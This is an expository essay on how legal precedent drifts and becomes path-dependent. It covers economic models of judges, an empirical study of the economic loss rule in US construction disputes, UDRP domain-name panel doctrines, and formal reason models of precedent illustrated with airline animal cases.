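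In their two models, every permitted change takes the same effort. Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), in *Stare Decisis*, argue that a judge must work harder to justify a larger departure, since the written opinion must present the result as consistent with earlier cases. Judges in their model can move the threshold as far as they like, but the effort rises with the square of the distance, so each moves it only part of the way.

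Suppose each judge moves the threshold one-fifth of the way towards their own preference. Starting from Vance's 0.2, Owens moves it to 0.32. If Vance gets the next case, she moves it back to about 0.30, and another judge like Owens then moves it to about 0.40. After ten further decisions, the first judge's choice accounts for only about 11% of the threshold, and after twenty for about 1%. If judges like Vance and Owens are equally common, the threshold never settles completely but keeps moving around 0.5, typically within about 0.1 of it.

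This comes closest to Cardozo's picture, and it depends on the balance of judges' preferences. If the average judge preferred 0.6, the threshold would move to 0.6 and fluctuate around it, wherever the first court had set it. The model therefore has little long-run path dependence, but it allows any amount of drift if most judges lean the same way.

Fernandez and Ponzetto also show what could go wrong if courts followed precedent very strictly but could distinguish cases on any ground, even an irrelevant one. Suppose Owens cannot change Vance's threshold and knows nothing about crowds, but may make liability depend on the colour of the dog's collar. The colour is unrelated to danger, so his only good use for it is to write the conditions so that no owner is ever liable. He prefers that to Vance's rule. Later judges, bound by his decision, could not make liability depend on aggressiveness again,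 and the law would stay at an extreme that nobody wanted.

Real doctrines rarely collapse like this, which Fernandez and Ponzetto take as evidence against such a strict view of precedent. But irrelevant distinctions are fairly common. As American courts extended manufacturers' liability to consumers, they created separate exceptions for soap, hair dye, dog food and fish food.

Analogies between fields have mixed effects in the same model. In 1896 a New York court treated a steamboat as an inn and held the company liable to a passenger under the rules for innkeepers, although railways did not have the same liability. Judges who compare fields like this must justify departures from both sets of cases, which makes both rules more stable but also pulls them together. Suppose the best threshold is 0.5 for dogs and 0.8 for horses, and a quarter of the burden of justifying any change depends on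 its distance from the other animal's rule. With the same overall burden as before, the thresholds end up averaging 0.6 and 0.7, and more decisions will not correct these errors.

### The leaking window

Depending on the model, a line of cases might improve with each distinction, jump back and forth, or wander around an average. Niblett, Posner and Shleifer followed one doctrine through the American state courts from 1970 to 2005 to find out what happens in practice (*The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, 2010). Shleifer had helped to prove the Cardozo theorem, and Richard Posner, a federal judge, had proposed in 1973 that the common law tends towards efficiency.

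They chose the economic loss rule, which limits what people can claim in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Suppose a builder installs windows carelessly and they let in the rain. The owner cannot sue in tort for the cost of reinstalling them, because that loss is purely economic, but may still have a claim under the contract. If the water ruins the furniture, the owner can sue in tort, because the builder's carelessness has damaged other property.

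The modern rule comes from a 1965 California case about a truck with defective brakes. The truck overturned without hurting the buyer or damaging anything else, and the court held that the buyer could recover repair costs and lost profits only under the warranty. Courts began applying the rule to construction in the 1970s. The rule is probably efficient there, because owners and builders can usually agree in advance who will bear such losses, and they know their business better than a judge does.

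Niblett and colleagues searched a legal database for every state appellate decision that considered the rule in a construction dispute. They counted claims against different defendants separately, even within the same appeal, which gave 461 disputes. Owners brought 71% of the claims and builders 26%. For each dispute, they recorded whether the court applied the rule or made an exception, and the main exception it used.

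Niblett and colleagues called an exception generally recognised if the great majority of states accepted it. Examples include fraud, damage to other property (as with the furniture), and some duties, such as those a legislature has imposed on builders by statute. They called an exception idiosyncratic if other courts had rejected it. Courts in Colorado, for example, allow homeowners to sue a builder for careless work despite the rule, while courts in Utah do not. Some courts also made an exception for owners who had no claim under a contract, or applied the rule only to businesses. For every dispute they put in this category, Niblett and colleagues found one with similar facts in which a court had applied the rule.

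Courts applied the rule in about 63% of the disputes. They used a generally recognised exception in 114 (25%) and an idiosyncratic one in 57 (12%).

### Agreement, then new exceptions

If case law corrects itself, courts might try many exceptions and then drop the ones that most states reject. For about 25 years, they seemed to be doing this.

| Exceptions as a share of disputes | Earlier trend | Later trend |
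|---|---|---|
| All exceptions | Fell, 1970–1987 (*t* = −1.97) | Rose, 1988–2005 (*t* = 2.28) |
| Generally recognised | Fell to about 20% by the mid-1980s | Rose to about 30% from the mid-1990s, then fell back to 20%; the rise was not significant |
| Idiosyncratic | Fell to about 10% by the mid-1990s (*t* = −2.03) | Rose, 1995–2005 (*t* = 1.83) |

Niblett and colleagues remark that if they had written ten years earlier, they would have concluded that courts had settled on the rule with its recognised exceptions. Idiosyncratic exceptions then became more common again, although no change in construction explained it. Courts were mostly adopting exceptions that other courts had already considered and rejected. This matters for the Cardozo theorem, in which the law improves because judges learn to use new facts. An exception that Utah's courts have rejected is hardly new information, even if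 it is a good idea.

The statistical evidence for the late rise is moderate. The *t* value compares a trend with the uncertainty in measuring it. If there were no trend, a value of at least 1.83 in either direction would occur by chance about one time in fifteen. The whole sample also contains only 57 idiosyncratic decisions, and the dividing year differs between measures. If Niblett and colleagues chose the dividing years because the curves appeared to bend there, the *t* values somewhat overstate the evidence.

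A broader measure supports the result. It adds 61 disputes in which a court accepted an idiosyncratic exception as valid law but found that the facts did not fit it. With the 57, that makes 118 disputes, about a quarter of the sample, and the increase after 1995 is slightly clearer in this larger group (*t* = 2.01). However, the earlier decline is no longer statistically significant, so courts may never have agreed as closely as the first measure suggests.

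### Fifty separate paths

The states also moved in different directions. Exceptions became less common in California over time and more common in Florida, New York and Illinois. The rates differed too. Among the five states with the most disputes, California's courts made exceptions in 53% of cases and New York's in 16%. Kentucky's courts made an exception in every dispute in the sample, while courts in Wyoming, Kansas, Virginia and Maine never did. Niblett and colleagues could not explain the differences by region, economic growth, how states choose their judges, or the judges' political views.

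They suggest that New York's strictness may reflect Cardozo's continuing influence. In 1931 he held that an accountant who audits a company carelessly does not owe damages to a lender who relied on the audit. Most states have since abandoned that rule, but New York has kept it. If they are right, one prestigious early decision was still influencing building disputes seventy years later, which looks more like path dependence than like judges' eccentricities cancelling out.

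Courts seem to use idiosyncratic exceptions somewhat less as they gain experience. States with more disputes used them less often, and in states with more than ten disputes, the exceptions were more common in the first ten than in later ones. This is the study's best evidence for self-correction. But about three-quarters of the idiosyncratic decisions since 1997 came from states with at least ten disputes, so experience did not prevent the later increase.

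Litigants also had some influence, as Priest and Rubin expected. As courts rejected claims for negligence, owners and builders more often alleged fraud or misrepresentation, which the rule was less likely to block. This shift helps explain the use of recognised exceptions, but not the rise of idiosyncratic ones. It also shows that people bring the claims courts are likely to accept, whether or not the existing rule is efficient.

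Sympathy may also have mattered. Courts used idiosyncratic exceptions in 18% of disputes between a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner, and a strong defendant, such as a manufacturer, compared with 7% when both sides were strong. The rate was also 18% when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, which does not fit this explanation, though there were only 34 such disputes. Courts were more likely to use these exceptions when the parties had no written contract with each other, but after 1997 they increasingly used them even when there was one.

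The US Supreme Court endorsed the economic loss rule in 1986 in a case about faulty ship turbines, but its decision did not bind state courts. Plaintiffs recovered nothing in 76% of the later disputes in which a state court cited the decision, compared with 63% of those in which it did not. The decision may have persuaded judges, or judges who had already decided against the plaintiff may have liked to cite it. Either way, the convergence did not speed up after 1986, and state courts cited the decision less and less from the early 1990s.

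### How much one rule can prove

As with the Section 1983 appeals, the disputes in the sample are probably less clear-cut than most, so how often plaintiffs win is a poor guide to the state of the law. Niblett and colleagues answer that they recorded the rule each court announced, not just who won. This is a good answer for contradictions, since if courts in Colorado and Utah announce opposite rules for similar facts, it does not matter how unusual the facts are. It is less convincing for the trends, because the share of disputes with an exception still depends on which disputes people appeal, and that mix may have changed over 35 years.

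The database search probably also distorted the early years. It missed many decisions from the 1970s and 1980s that never mentioned the economic loss rule, and plaintiffs probably won a larger share of those. If so, the courts' early movement towards the rule was stronger than it appears in the figures.

A defender of the common law could also call this rule an unfair test, because it lies on a disputed border between contract and tort. Niblett and colleagues accept that courts would probably agree sooner on a less controversial doctrine. They reply that everyone expects agreement when the answer is obvious, and that the interesting question is what happens when reasonable people differ. That seems right, but it limits the conclusion to controversial doctrines.

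Perhaps the hardest problem is that nobody knows for certain which rule is efficient. Niblett and colleagues tested two candidates, the rule without exceptions and the rule with the recognised ones, and courts settled on neither. Each exception could still have been efficient on facts the opinions did not mention, and the researchers admit that their data cannot disprove this. But they point out that construction is much the same in every state, and that judges dissented in 19% of the disputes with idiosyncratic exceptions, compared with 9% of those with recognised ones. If the idiosyncratic exceptions had been obviously sensible given the details, judges who knew those details should not have disagreed so often.

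The courts may not have been aiming for efficiency. In a New Jersey case from 1965, a family bought a defective carpet from a dealer who then went out of business, which made the dealer's warranty worthless. The court let the buyer sue the manufacturer in tort. A judge could reasonably think that negotiating a better warranty, as an economist might recommend, was too much to ask of someone buying a carpet.

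In 88% of the disputes, courts either applied the rule or used an exception that most states accept, so the study does not show that the law was chaotic. A person who looked at only one state might have found its law fairly settled. In 1995, the trend was good evidence that the doctrine was correcting itself, but the courts did not keep converging over the next ten years.

Later work has not supported the stronger versions of the theory. Miceli (2010) models both how litigants select cases and what judges prefer, and applies the model to American accident law. *Rethinking the Efficiency of the Common Law* (2019) compares judge-made law to an open-source software platform, to which many people contribute separate parts. It concludes that making law this way has not generally produced more efficient rules in torts, bankruptcy, patents or corporate law. Its argument rests on legal history and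 theory rather than a statistical test like the one on building disputes, but it covers far more of the law.

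## Domain-name disputes: a short policy applied by thousands of panels

State courts disagreed about leaking windows partly because no single court could settle the question for all of them. The panels that decide disputes over internet domain names have no higher court at all. They apply the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), a short text adopted in 1999 by ICANN, the non-profit corporation responsible for endings such as .com. The policy targets cybersquatting, which is registering a company's trademark as a domain name to sell the name to the company or mislead its customers.

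Everyone who registers a .com name accepts the policy as part of the contract. To win the name, a trademark owner must prove that it is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no rights or legitimate interests in it, and that it "has been registered and is being used in bad faith" (ICANN, 1999). Panels have argued about that last requirement since the policy began.

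### Eighty thousand cases and no appeal

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, recommended the policy and administers many of the disputes. WIPO reports more than 80,000 cases since 1999, up from 37,000 in early 2017, and nearly 500 panellists. Other organisations also appoint panels, so the total number of cases is higher.

Panellists do this work part-time, alone or in threes, and usually decide from written submissions alone. WIPO publishes their decisions in a searchable database. Earlier decisions do not strictly bind panellists, but they try to be consistent so that people can predict the result. The losing party can sue in a national court but cannot appeal to another panel.

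Like this database, a repository of labelled cases for an AI system combines a short text with many similar cases, each with one of a few possible outcomes, and serves deciders who work separately. But panellists read the parties' arguments and explain their decisions, which a labeller need not do. Trademark owners choose which disputes enter the database, whereas an AI developer can choose its own examples. The developer can also delete or relabel a bad case, which nobody does to a panel's decision.

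### A name that nobody used

In January 2000 Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, complained about telstra.org. The holder went by Nuclear Marshmallows, which was not a registered business name, and had given contact details that belonged to unconnected people. The domain name led to no website, and there was no sign that the holder had advertised it or offered to sell it. Andrew Christie, the panellist in *Telstra Corporation Limited v. Nuclear Marshmallows* (2000), had to decide whether someone who does nothing with a domain name can be using it in bad faith.

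Christie began by reading "and" strictly, so that bad faith at registration was not enough. Trademark owners had asked ICANN for "or" in 1999, pointing out that cybersquatters often register names in bulk and leave them unused. ICANN's staff had advised against the change.

Christie then held that inaction can be a form of use. The policy gives four examples of evidence of bad-faith registration and use. Only one, attracting visitors to a website by confusing them about who runs it, requires the holder to do something with the name. The others concern the holder's purpose, such as registering a name mainly to sell it to the trademark owner, which the holder can pursue while leaving the name idle. The list is also explicitly incomplete.

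The ruling was narrow because it rested on a combination of facts. Telstra's trademark was widely known, and the domain holder had shown no plans to use the name honestly, had concealed its identity and had supplied false contact details. Christie could not conceive of any legitimate use for it.

This was a sensible result, since squatters could otherwise defeat the policy by waiting. But it is hard to reconcile with the history that Christie quoted. Trademark owners had wanted "or" because they thought the policy would not reach unused names, and ICANN's staff saw some merit in the point but did not change the text. The use requirement also added little in this case, because Christie relied on the same facts, the registrant's hidden identity and the lack of any plausible legitimate use, to find bad faith both at registration and in use.

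### From five circumstances to a list of factors

Lawyers call this doctrine passive holding, and panels soon applied it to different facts. In *Mars, Incorporated v. Vanilla, Ltd*, decided in September 2000, the holder had stockpiled thousands of names, which the panel treated as a sign of bad faith. Mars's trademark, AQUARIAN, was an ordinary word with many innocent uses, whereas "Telstra" appears to be invented. A panel in a case filed in 2007 ordered the transfer of numberone.com, and WIPO still lists that decision as an example of the doctrine.

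WIPO summarises the panels' views in a guide called the WIPO Overview. The latest edition, version 3.1, appeared in February 2026, according to iGERENT's *WIPO 3.1 update*. WIPO's marked-up comparison with the 2017 edition shows how the test has changed.

| | *Telstra*, 2000 | Overview, 2017 | Overview, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark | Strong reputation and widely known | Degree of distinctiveness or reputation | Same as 2017 |
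| Holder's plans | No evidence of any good-faith use | No response, or no such evidence | Same as 2017 |
| Identity | Active steps to conceal it | Concealing it, or giving false contact details | Active steps to conceal it |
| Contact details | False, and never corrected | Part of the factor above | False or inaccurate |
| Possible good-faith use | None conceivable, given all of the above | Implausibility is one factor among four | Overall plausibility, given all of the above |

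Christie inferred from the other circumstances that no honest use was conceivable. The 2017 edition listed this as one more factor, so a panel could in principle find bad faith without it. The 2026 edition makes it the overall question again. Under that edition, panels also should not normally hold it against a holder that the registrar has redacted their details for privacy. The current test is still looser than the original, because an innocent use can be implausible without being inconceivable.

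The 2026 edition cites 23 decisions on passive holding. Panels ordered a transfer in all 12 decisions from 2000 to 2017, but refused to order a transfer in 5 of the 11 since 2020. WIPO chose these decisions as illustrations, so they do not measure how often such complaints succeed, but they suggest that WIPO now thinks the limits of the doctrine need illustrating.

### Turning a good registration bad

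M. Scott Donahey decided the first case brought under the policy, and held that a complainant must prove that the domain name was both registered and used in bad faith. In 2009 he said he had been wrong. He set out his new view in July in *City Views*, where the complaint failed anyway, and used it in August to support a transfer in *Octogen Pharmacal Company, Inc. v. Domains By Proxy, Inc* (2009).

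That dispute involved a family business that sold a pain-relieving ointment. The company president's son registered octogen.com in 1999, and for years the name led to a website promoting the ointment. In 2006 he began using it for his own internet business. The company registered its trademark only in 2007 and had not proved when any earlier rights began. Panels generally held that nobody can register a name in bad faith before the trademark exists, unless they know the trademark is coming.

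Donahey argued mainly by analogy with *Telstra*. He reasoned that if a panel can find bad-faith use where the holder has not actively used the name, it can find bad-faith registration where the holder had no bad intention when registering it. The policy's example about confusing website visitors seemed to support him, since it mentions only use but counts as evidence of both registration and use in bad faith.

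He also relied on paragraph 2 of the policy, in which holders promise not to knowingly use a name illegally. Because that promise covers future use, he thought breaking it could retroactively make the original registration a bad-faith one. And he found it odd that panels judged the buyer of a name by their intentions at purchase, but judged someone who renewed a name by their intentions when they first registered it, even if they renewed it to exploit a trademark.

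Donahey may not have needed the new theory to decide the case. He found that the son had registered the name knowing that the company claimed rights in it, which comes close to ordinary bad faith at registration. So the theory entered the case law through one decision where it made no difference and another where it may have made little.

Other panels quickly took it up, and by January 2010 six decisions from three dispute-resolution providers had endorsed some version of it. In one of them, *Ville de Paris*, the panel reasoned that the policy's list of examples is not exhaustive and already includes one that does not mention the holder's original intentions, so other kinds of bad use should be enough too.

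### The objections

According to *Disturbing the Careful Balance Between Trademark Owners and Domain Name Registrants* (2010), a blog post by the law firm Levine Samuel, the first detailed critique came in the *Torus* decision of January 2010. Later that month, Alan Limbury answered both of Donahey's arguments in *Validas, LLC v. SMVS Consultancy Private Limited* (2010). Limbury assumed that the holder of validas.com had owned the domain since 2000, before an American telecommunications company adopted the name Validas in 2007. The holder later used the domain to lure away the company's customers.

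Limbury thought that people break a promise when they misbehave, not when they make it, unless the contract says otherwise. The policy calls the conduct in the example about website visitors "evidence" of bad faith, and other evidence can outweigh it. A holder who registered a name seven years before the trademark existed has very good evidence of innocence. Limbury concluded that the new reading would turn "and" into "or", and that only ICANN could make that change. He refused the transfer, although he had no doubt the holder was now acting in bad faith.

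The wording seems to favour Limbury. The US Congress had used "or" in its own 1999 cybersquatting law (CircleID, *Core Principles of Domain Name Law Created in UDRP Proceedings*, 2017), so the difference between the two words was hardly obscure at the time.

Early precedent favoured holders who had registered a domain name in good faith and later used it in bad faith. When Tony Willoughby reviewed the precedents in *Camon v. Intelli-Pet* (WIPO, 2010), WIPO's index listed 17 such cases. Panels had refused the complaint in all of the first 15, from 2000 to 2006, and Willoughby said that many more panels had taken the same view. The US appeals court in *Gopets Ltd. v. Edward Hise, et al* (2011) describes a typical refusal from 2006. The panellist doubted that the holders of gopets.com had ever seriously planned a website there, but let them keep the name because one of them had registered it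 five years before the GoPets company existed.

In August 2010 Donahey sat on a three-member panel in *A. Nattermann & Cie. GmbH and Sanofi-aventis v. Watson Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2010) and was outvoted. Watson had registered ferrlecit.com in 1999 while it was the licensed American distributor of Ferrlecit, an iron treatment. When the licence ended, it used the site to promote a rival product and asked $25,000 for the name. The majority agreed that this was bad faith but found that Watson had registered the name in good faith. They listed eight recent decisions that had rejected *Octogen* and cited the 1999 report in which WIPO proposed the policy for "deliberate, bad faith abusive registration".

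Donahey's dissent was stronger than his original decision. He argued that the policy exists to stop people misleading consumers, which Watson was plainly doing. He cited several decisions, from 2001 onward, in which panels had held that a distributor's registration can come to count as bad faith when the distributorship ends. He also pointed out that the people who defended "and" in 1999 had said that later conduct is usually the only way to discover why someone registered a name. The majority accepted that later conduct can be evidence of the original motive, but thought it could not replace that motive.

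The 2026 overview largely adopts the majority view. WIPO reports that panels have not followed retroactive bad faith since the 2009 and 2010 cases. Registering a name before the trademark exists will not normally count as bad faith unless the holder was anticipating the trademark, for instance after news of a merger. Renewing a name does not by itself count as registering it in bad faith. The rule on renewal is open to some doubt because, as Levine Samuel noted, holders repeat the promise in paragraph 2 whenever they ask to "maintain or renew" a name. Complainants still try the argument, and DomainGang's *DrivenData.com complaint backfires with Reverse Domain Name Hijacking finding* reports a recent case in which a three-member panel rejected it.

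A weaker form of Donahey's idea survives. If a holder's reason for registering a name is unclear and they later use it to confuse visitors, a panel may infer that they registered it in bad faith, and the holder then has to rebut that inference.

### Why panels kept one extension and rejected the other

The simplest explanation is the policy's wording. "Use" is vague enough to include keeping a name in reserve, whereas *Octogen* left the words "has been registered" with almost no effect. Most of the panels that rejected *Octogen* gave this reason, and it probably explains much of the result. But panels did not always read the policy so strictly. Donahey noted that since 2000 they had read "is being used" to include any use since registration, even if it had stopped. *Telstra* itself left the use requirement with little effect when a squatter hides behind a false name.

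Timing probably mattered too. Christie decided *Telstra* within seven weeks of the complaint, when there were hardly any precedents, whereas Donahey was challenging almost ten years of them. In 2004 one panel said it would have seen no good reason to treat renewal differently from registration if so many earlier panels had not done so, and in 2006 another followed the consensus for the sake of "clarity and certainty". The 2004 decision is fairly direct evidence of path dependence, because the panel evidently preferred a different rule but applied the established one.

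Still, panels had reached that rule in 2000 by reading the policy, so precedent reinforced an interpretation that the text already supported. The distributor cases better test whether an early start is enough. They supported Donahey and some were almost as old, but they did not persuade the majority in *Nattermann*. The early consensus may also have been weaker than WIPO's index suggests. Michael Froomkin, a law professor who had helped draft the policy, complained in 2002 that many arbitrators were reading "and" as "or". A panel that did so without noticing would probably not have appeared in the index under this question.

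Sympathy for trademark owners cannot explain the difference, because they had a sympathetic case in both lines. Willoughby wrote that he took no pleasure in his decision. The panellists' reputations cannot explain it either, because the new reading had the support of two of the most influential people in the system. Donahey had written the first decision under the policy, and his dissent attributes *Ville de Paris* to the same panellist as *Telstra*.

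The practical consequences fit the outcomes better. Without *Telstra*, any squatter could escape the policy by leaving a name unused. Limbury estimated that good-faith registration followed by bad-faith use had been an issue in only about 1% of decided cases, when complainants had filed nearly 17,000 cases. Panels could therefore reject *Octogen* without making the policy useless. They rarely gave this as a reason, so it is hard to know how much it influenced them.

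An appeal court could have made panels reject the new reading, but WIPO's overview probably did not. Willoughby noted that in early 2010 the overview did not directly address the question, and panels had largely rejected the reading by that August. WIPO does have some influence over panels, because it appoints panellists and brings them together for meetings, and it says that it is now uncommon to find a case that does not cite the overview. The overview may have helped to prevent a revival of the new reading.

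The way panellists used earlier cases may have been more important. In the New York boiler case, Lott relied on the most recent comparison and barely considered the poison case that began the series. Limbury, Willoughby and the majority in *Nattermann* went back over ten years of decisions and also checked the wording of the policy. A searchable database made the decisions easy to review, and the policy is short enough to reread every time. *Octogen* was only one analogy away from *Telstra* but much further from the policy's wording.

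Panels have not checked *Telstra* against the policy's text in the same way. When WIPO revised the passive-holding test in 2026, it said it was clarifying "the original test", meaning Christie's. ICANN can still change the policy's wording, and WIPO and the ICA, a trade association for domain-name investors, have prepared a review of the policy for ICANN to consider (WIPO and ICA, 2025).

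## How the order of cases fixes the rule

In 2004, a domain-name panel followed an established rule on renewals because other panels had already decided the question, although it apparently preferred a different rule. Since 2011, John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, has worked on what legal theorists call the reason model, which describes what such earlier decisions settle and what they leave open.

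In the model, every judgment ranks the reasons on each side, and later courts must respect that ranking. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that courts build up a shared ranking of reasons, one case at a time, more than they write and amend rules. He also proves that this account is equivalent to a more familiar one, in which a later court may narrow an earlier rule if the narrower version still supports the original result, as in the wheelchair case.

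### Factors and rankings

The model describes a dispute as a set of factors, which are facts that favour one side or the other. *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who sues an airline for discrimination because it would not let him bring his pet crocodile on board. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, which favours the passenger (factor *p*). It also posed a safety or hygiene risk, which favours the airline (factor *d*). The court rules for the airline because of the risk.

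Mullins writes a case as ⟨*X*, *R*, *s*⟩, where *X* is the set of factors present, *R* is the reason the court gave, and *s* is the side that won. *R* must consist of factors in *X* that favour *s*. The crocodile case is ⟨{*p*, *d*}, {*d*}, airline⟩.

Each case then ranks some sets of factors above others. A set *U* ranks below a set *V*, written *U* < *V*, if two conditions hold:

- *U* contains only factors that favoured the losing side and were present in the case.
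- *V* contains only factors that favour the winning side, and includes everything in *R*.

The crocodile case gives {*p*} < {*d*}, meaning the risk outweighs the leash or cage. A collection of cases is inconsistent if it ranks some *U* below some *V* and also *V* below *U*. A court may decide a new case either way, for any reason present in the facts, as long as adding its decision keeps the collection consistent.

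A ruling whose reasoning relies on fewer facts applies to more later cases. If the court had also relied on the passenger's failure to warn the airline, its ruling would not have covered passengers who did warn it.

### Two judges in either order

Suppose two judges hear all the animal cases. Judge Marsh thinks a risk outweighs a leash or cage, and Judge Lowe thinks the opposite. If Marsh hears the crocodile case, {*p*} < {*d*} becomes law, and Lowe must rule for the airline whenever those are the only two factors. If Lowe hears it, {*d*} < {*p*} becomes law, and Marsh must rule for the passenger. The law therefore depends on which judge hears the crocodile case, even though the facts and the judges' views are the same either way.

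Suppose Marsh decided her case first. Lowe then hears a case about a leashed dog that also poses a risk, but this one is the passenger's assistance animal (factor *e*). He cannot rule for the passenger on the basis of the leash, since that would give {*d*} < {*p*} and contradict Marsh. But he can distinguish her case by relying on *e*, which was absent from it. This gives {*d*} < {*e*}, which doesn't conflict with the existing ranking.

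Lowe does the same in two more cases. In one, the passenger has bought the animal its own ticket (factor *f*), and in the other the flight lasts less than an hour (factor *g*).

| Case | Factors present | Winner | Reason | What the case adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marsh | *p*, *d* | Airline | *d* | Risk outweighs leash or cage |
| 2. Lowe | *p*, *d*, *e* | Passenger | *e* | Assistance animal outweighs risk |
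| 3. Lowe | *p*, *d*, *f* | Passenger | *f* | Separate ticket outweighs risk |
| 4. Lowe | *p*, *d*, *g* | Passenger | *g* | Short flight outweighs risk |

Marsh's ruling is still good law, but it now decides a case only if none of the three new factors is present. Suppose that 20% of disputes over restrained animals that pose a risk involve an assistance animal, 90% involve a separate ticket and 50% involve a short flight, and that these factors are independent. Marsh's ruling then controls 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4% of these disputes. The passenger must win the other 96% unless the airline can point to something new in its own favour.

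Lowe was free to make these exceptions but not obliged to. If Marsh had heard the assistance-dog case, she could have ruled for the airline again because of the risk, which would have given {*p*, *e*} < {*d*} and prevented Lowe from using that exception later. So whoever hears the first case on each new factor decides how it ranks against the risk. If a coin toss assigns each of the three cases to a judge, there are eight equally likely sets of results, all consistent with Marsh's original ruling.

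The first ruling also affects which questions courts have to answer. If Lowe had gone first, the passenger with the leashed assistance dog would have won on the leash alone. No court would have had to compare *e* with *d*, and the case of an unleashed assistance dog would still be open. But because Marsh went first, Lowe had to rely on *e* alone, so his ruling covers unleashed assistance dogs too. Owners of assistance dogs were therefore better protected after a first decision for the airline than they would have been after a first decision for the passenger.

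The model doesn't require the new factor to be important. Marsh may think that buying a ticket for a cat has nothing to do with safety, but Lowe can use it if it counts in the passenger's favour at all. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, by contrast, a new fact helps because it is relevant to the danger.

Mullins notes that Horty's basic model goes straight from factors to a result, whereas judges often reason in steps, and that it ignores the difference between higher and lower courts. The model also records each factor only as present or absent, so it treats a crocodile and a muddy terrier as the same risk. A judge might reasonably think that a ruling on the first has little bearing on the second. Extended versions of the model allow factors to vary by degree.

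### Drift in the gaps

Distinguishing a case can only add to the ranking. Reversing {*p*} < {*d*} requires overruling, which removes Marsh's case and the rankings it established. A court would also have to overrule any later cases that repeated her ranking. Otherwise, the rule can change only when a new case contains a factor that the earlier cases did not weigh.

That leaves plenty of room for drift. Each decision in the example settled an open question, yet the usual result shifted from a win for the airline to a win for the passenger. If the list of factors were fixed, the gaps would eventually run out, much as the open questions shrink in Sigstad and Spamann's model. But new gaps keep appearing because passengers bring animals in circumstances that nobody had considered.

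The ranking also has no connection to a founding text unless someone adds one. Suppose the statute says that an airline may refuse any animal that poses a safety or hygiene risk. Lowe's three decisions are hard to reconcile with that sentence, yet they pass the model's test, which only compares decisions with one another. A court could check each new ruling perfectly against all the earlier ones and still move steadily away from the statute.

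One way to include the text is to treat it as the first case, an imaginary dispute in which *p*, *e*, *f* and *g* are all present along with *d*, and the airline wins because of *d*. Every combination of those four passenger factors then ranks below the risk, so all three of Lowe's exceptions are impermissible. But if the next passenger has a doctor's letter, which the imaginary case didn't include, Lowe can distinguish the statute just as he distinguished Marsh.

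A stricter method is to stipulate that no consideration on the passenger's side, even one nobody has thought of yet, can outweigh a risk. This holds the law to the text, but it also means that a blind passenger with a muddy guide dog loses, however small the risk. Results like this led New York's judges to start making exceptions to the privity rule.

### Rereading an old case

So far, the reason for each decision has been fixed, but Mullins points out that real courts sometimes change it afterwards. Suppose Marsh next hears a case about an assistance dog that poses a risk and is not on a leash. Lowe's ruling in the second case relied only on the fact that the dog was an assistance animal, so Marsh should rule for the passenger. But the dog in Lowe's case was also on a leash, so Marsh can say that Lowe's decision really depended on both facts and doesn't apply to a loose dog.

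Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation. The new reason must include every factor in the old one, and any factor it adds must have been present in the original case. For example, Marsh could not claim that Lowe had relied on a separate ticket, because that passenger had not bought one. The House of Lords used the technique on the doctrine of common employment, under which a worker injured by a fellow employee could hold that employee liable but not the employer. It reread the earlier cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity.

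Reinterpretation removes part of the ranking, whereas distinguishing adds to it. Lowe's case originally established {*d*} < {*e*}. On Marsh's reading it establishes only {*d*} < {*p*, *e*}, so she is free to rule for the airline and establish {*e*} < {*d*}. She would then have reversed a settled ranking in two steps without expressly overruling any case.

Some theorists would call this ordinary distinguishing, because the absence of a leash is a new factor in the airline's favour. Mullins accepts that this works in the dog's case but doubts that it works in general. A court may not know whether an animal was on a leash, and the absence of a fact that helps one side does not always help the other. If a company bribes a rival's employee, that supports the rival's claim that the company stole its trade secrets, but not bribing anyone is no defence.

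If courts could reinterpret every case as narrowly as possible, the reasons they gave would have no formal effect. A precedent would bind only when the new case was at least as strong for the side that won the precedent, with all the same factors favouring that side and no additional ones against it. Horty regards reinterpretation as a form of overruling. Mullins largely agrees but calls it constrained overruling, because the old facts and result survive. Mullins also thinks it may suit only courts with the power to overrule.

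Later cases can also make a reason harder to reread. Suppose another court had applied Lowe's reason to an assistance dog with its own ticket but no leash. If courts must reread related cases together, Marsh's version fails because the second case had no leash, and a version that required a ticket fails because the first case had no ticket. The two cases share only one passenger factor, *e*, so no narrower reason fits both.

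Two cases are enough here because they differ. Twenty more cases about leashed assistance dogs would have left Marsh's version available, so the variety of facts to which courts have applied a reason protects it more than the number of times they have applied it. Mullins is inclined to see this as a demand for coherence rather than a strict prohibition. Marsh could still reread Lowe's case on its own, but she would look opportunistic.

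### Precedents that reach beyond their holdings

In the reason model, a judge may decide either way when the ranking does not settle the case. Capps (2026), in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent*, argues that a precedent can matter in such cases too. Judges regularly argue by analogy from cases whose holdings do not cover the dispute in front of them, which is hard to explain if a precedent has no legal effect beyond its holding. On Capps's account, a judge must treat the holding as true and then ask what else they would believe if they were really convinced of it.

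Capps's main example is *Bivens*, the 1971 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that people can sue federal agents for unconstitutional searches. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids such searches, does not mention a right to sue. Capps imagines a trial judge who is waiting for that decision because she must decide a similar claim under the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes. She doubts that either amendment implies a right to sue, but thinks that if one does, the other probably does too.

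| Which amendments imply a right to sue? | Her confidence before *Bivens* | After *Bivens* |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Fourth only | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Third only | 0.05 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.80 | 0 |

*Bivens* rules out the last two possibilities, so she scales up the probabilities of the other two to add up to 1. Her confidence in the Third Amendment claim rises from 0.15 to 0.67. She must now allow a claim she would have dismissed before *Bivens*, even though *Bivens* decided nothing about quartering soldiers in houses.

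### What happens to a mistake

Suppose *Bivens* was wrong, as this judge thought very likely. Under the reason model, the error would have a limited effect, because *Bivens* would rank the factors present in a search case. A claim about soldiers would involve different factors, so the judge could dismiss it. On Capps's theory, however, she has to set aside the view she held with 80% confidence and rule for the plaintiff in a second kind of case.

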